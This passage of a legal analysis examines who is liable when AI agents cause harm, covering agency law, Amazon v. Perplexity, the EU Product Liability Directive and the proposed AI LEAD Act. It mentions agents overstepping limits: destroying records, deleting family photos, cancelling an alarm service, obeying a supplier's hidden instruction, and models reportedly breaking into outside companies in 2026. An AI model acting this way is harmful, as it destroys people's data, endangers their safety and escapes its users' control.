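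Suppose the firm had used the agent's ranking to choose whom to lay off, and older employees ranked near the bottom because they wrote fewer, longer documents. They sue the firm and the agent's developer for age discrimination. Morrison Foerster (2026) explains that each defendant's share of liability would depend on its relative responsibility, and that the developer is not liable for uses it neither intended nor documented. A developer whose materials mentioned only duplicate subscriptions and unused storage would have a good defense.

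The Colorado General Assembly's text of the bill as the Senate passed it also counts a use that the developer "configured". The employees could argue that a developer who gave the agent access to everyone's activity data had configured it to compare people. The firm would have fewer defenses, because the law does not limit a deployer's liability for its own acts or omissions, and failing to look at how the agent chose people is an omission.

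Contracts may shift more of the cost to the firm. The law voids clauses that make one company pay for the other's discrimination, but the Senate's text exempted a developer from that ban if the use was unintended and the developer had met its documentation duties. Under that text, the developer could require the firm to cover its legal costs when the agent did something neither company had planned. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that xAI's lawsuit could still delay the law's January 2027 start.

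### Treating software like an employee

In the law of agency, an agent is a person who acts for another person, the principal, with the principal's consent and under the principal's control. An agent's acts bind the principal if the agent has actual authority, which the principal granted, or apparent authority, which the principal's behavior led others to believe the agent had. A related rule makes employers pay for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful.

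In an ordinary negligence suit, the firm can defend itself by showing that it chose a good product, tested it and set sensible permissions. If a court applied the employer's rule and treated the agent like an employee, none of this would help. The client would only need to show that a human clerk would have been careless to delete the records merely because nobody had opened them for fourteen months.

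In a 2024 essay, Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin described AI systems as risky agents without intentions. They therefore proposed that courts judge the software's behavior by objective standards, such as reasonable care, and hold the people and companies behind it responsible.

Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, agree that agency law identifies the right problems, such as an agent exceeding its authority, but object to applying it directly to software because incentives and penalties discipline people and have no effect on a program. They also warn that comparing software to human representatives helps those who argue that software is becoming conscious.

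Desai, a law professor, and Riedl, a computer scientist, treat agency law as a list of harms that engineers should prevent. Much of their solution relies on programming interfaces, through which programs send each other requests. For example, the storage company's interface could require a person to confirm a request before it deletes a volume. They also want developers to train models on the loyalty that a human representative owes a principal, which they find missing from current training. Finally, they want agents to explain their steps so that users can stop or reverse them.

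This would have prevented the deletion if someone had built the interface that way, but at PocketOS the interface allowed it. Better engineering does not determine who pays for lost records, so a court would still need a rule of liability.

Comparing agents to employees also has a drawback for victims. An employer is usually not liable for harm an employee causes while acting purely for private ends, such as a crash during a delivery driver's long detour to visit a friend. If the firm's agent had obeyed the supplier's hidden instruction, or pursued a goal left over from training, the firm could argue that the agent had likewise acted outside its job. The firm could not make that argument about a tool, but tort law normally holds the user of a tool liable only for using it carelessly. The client would therefore do better with the employee comparison when a careful firm's agent makes an ordinary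 mistake, and with the tool comparison when the agent's behavior had nothing to do with its work.

US courts have so far looked to relationships between people and companies. In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants claim that Workday's screening software discriminated against them. In 2024, a federal court in California allowed the claims to proceed on the theory that Workday acted as an agent of the employers who used the software. The legal agent was the company, which has money and can be sued, although PYMNTS describes the software as the agent. The court certified the case as a collective action in 2025, according to Insure Your Agent's *Future Proof The Authority Stack*. Neither ruling decided whether Workday discriminated.

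The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, came closer to addressing the legal status of the software itself in *Amazon v. Perplexity*. A trial court had barred Perplexity's shopping agent from Amazon on 9 March 2026. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) says the trial court did so because Amazon had not authorized the access, regardless of what its customers had allowed. The appeals court lifted the ban on 4 August, and MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that it turned down another request from Amazon on 10 September.

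Amazon had sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US law against hacking. The court held that the customer accesses Amazon with the agent's help, because the act concerns access by a person and a tool is not a person, "[h]owever advanced it is." Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) stresses that the ruling depended heavily on the agent's design. The agent ran in a browser on the customer's own computer, and Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's. A court could rule differently if a company's own servers acted directly on someone else's system.

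The ruling therefore attributes an agent's access to its user, which seems bad for the firm, but the court decided only what "access" means in that law and left tort claims open. It also described the agent as one that "cannot operate wholly independently" (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *9th Circuit reverses injunction*, 2026). A customer who asks for batteries and gets them has chosen the result, whereas the firm's manager chose only a number and a deadline.

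### Product liability in the European Union

A product liability claim is made against the manufacturer and does not require proof of carelessness. The claimant has to show that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused it. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, under which it was disputed whether software was a product.

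The new directive counts software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's machine or over the internet. An AI system is software, so nobody has to show that it meets the AI Act's definition. Free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt. The agent builder would be the manufacturer, and the model developer could also be liable if its model is a defective component.

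When a court decides whether a product was as safe as people are entitled to expect, the directive now requires it to consider the product's ability to keep learning or gain new features after sale. The preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior remains liable when that behavior causes harm. Most agents use a fixed model and do not learn in this sense, but a harmful subgoal closely fits the preamble's description of unexpected behavior.

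A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. The new directive also removes this defense for defects caused by software, updates or missing safety updates within the manufacturer's control, and control includes the ability to supply updates. If the agent went on sale in January, and the builder replaced the underlying model in March with one that began deleting files, the builder could not escape liability by showing that the agent was safe in January.

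The builder could still argue that no one could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge, though member states may exclude that defense. It would also have a defense if a manager's choice of a reckless target, and not a defect, caused the loss.

None of this helps the client, because only natural persons can claim under the directive. It covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data, but not property used exclusively for professional purposes or data used for professional purposes. The employees cannot recover either, because discrimination and invasion of privacy do not trigger liability on their own.

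Private users are in a much better position, although the AI Act gives them little help in supervising an agent. If the household agent deleted a family's only copies of its photographs, the family could claim the cost of recovering them. If it canceled the father's alarm service and he lay injured for hours because no one came, he could claim compensation for any harm the delay caused. Neither would have to prove that the builder had been careless, and the builder could not exclude this liability in its terms of service.

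A definition of AI can still matter indirectly. Courts must presume that a product is defective if it does not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. A claimant who relies on the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems has to show that the system is AI and high-risk. Courts can also presume a defect or the causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, whether or not the AI Act applies.

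The directive generally does not make a firm liable for merely using a product, because the firm is not the manufacturer. Insure Your Agent nevertheless includes deployers among those who face liability without fault. A firm can become liable under the directive if it substantially modifies the product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service.

A business client in the EU therefore has to rely on contract and on each country's own law of negligence. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make negligence claims easier. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and in some cases would have presumed that a defendant's fault caused what the AI did. The directive would have covered only systems that met the AI Act's definition of an AI system. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025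 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

### The proposed US product liability law

The AI LEAD Act, the Durbin and Hawley bill, might give the client a claim that the EU directive does not. As introduced in the U.S. Senate (2025), it refers to harm to businesses as well as consumers, and it defines a claimant as any person who sues, which includes companies. But the section that creates the right to sue names only attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals, so a court might not let a business client sue. Of these routes, only the bill would make the claim itself depend on a definition of AI, and that definition refers to "human- or machine-defined objectives", which leaves little doubt that it covers systems that set their own subgoals.

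If a court let the client sue, the client could argue that the agent's design was careless, that its warnings were inadequate, that it broke an express promise, or that it was unreasonably dangerous when used or misused in a foreseeable way. On the last ground, the developer would be liable even if it had taken all possible care. To prove a design defect, the client would normally have to show a reasonable alternative, such as a pause before irreversible deletions. The bill also lets a court infer a defect from the circumstances if that kind of accident ordinarily results from a defect.

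Under the bill, a deployer would be liable as a developer only if it had substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. The firm did neither, so the claim would be against the builder and perhaps the model developer. If they were insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the firm could be liable in their place. The bill would also make unenforceable any contract clause that unreasonably limits a developer's liability to its customers. It has been before the Senate Judiciary Committee since September 2025.

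### No ruling yet on an unplanned act

No court appears to have decided who pays when an AI agent destroys something in pursuit of a subgoal that no person chose. The decided cases mostly concern what software told people. Schneier on Security's *AI and Liability* (2026) discusses a German ruling against Google over its AI-written search summaries, though the ruling might not survive further review. It also mentions a pending lawsuit in Ontario by the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac, whom a Google summary falsely described as a sex offender. Such cases help establish that a company is responsible for its system's output, but they do not involve a step the system took toward a user's goal.

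Claims against developers are becoming more common in the United States. PYMNTS reports that Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI on a product liability theory. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* describes a US ruling that could extend liability beyond the company that built an application to the rest of the AI supply chain. Under that approach, the client might be able to hold the model developer liable as well as the agent builder, but it would still have to show a defect.

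Nobody had told OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to attack outside companies in the 2026 break-ins, so a lawsuit over them could have produced a ruling. But the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive has no plans to sue OpenAI. Experts quoted there expect future suits to depend on negligence and whether the developer could have foreseen the break-in. A claim under the hacking law would be harder because it requires intent, and no court has considered whose intent counts when a program causes an intrusion. California's suit against OpenAI is still pending, but it concerns the company's own conduct.
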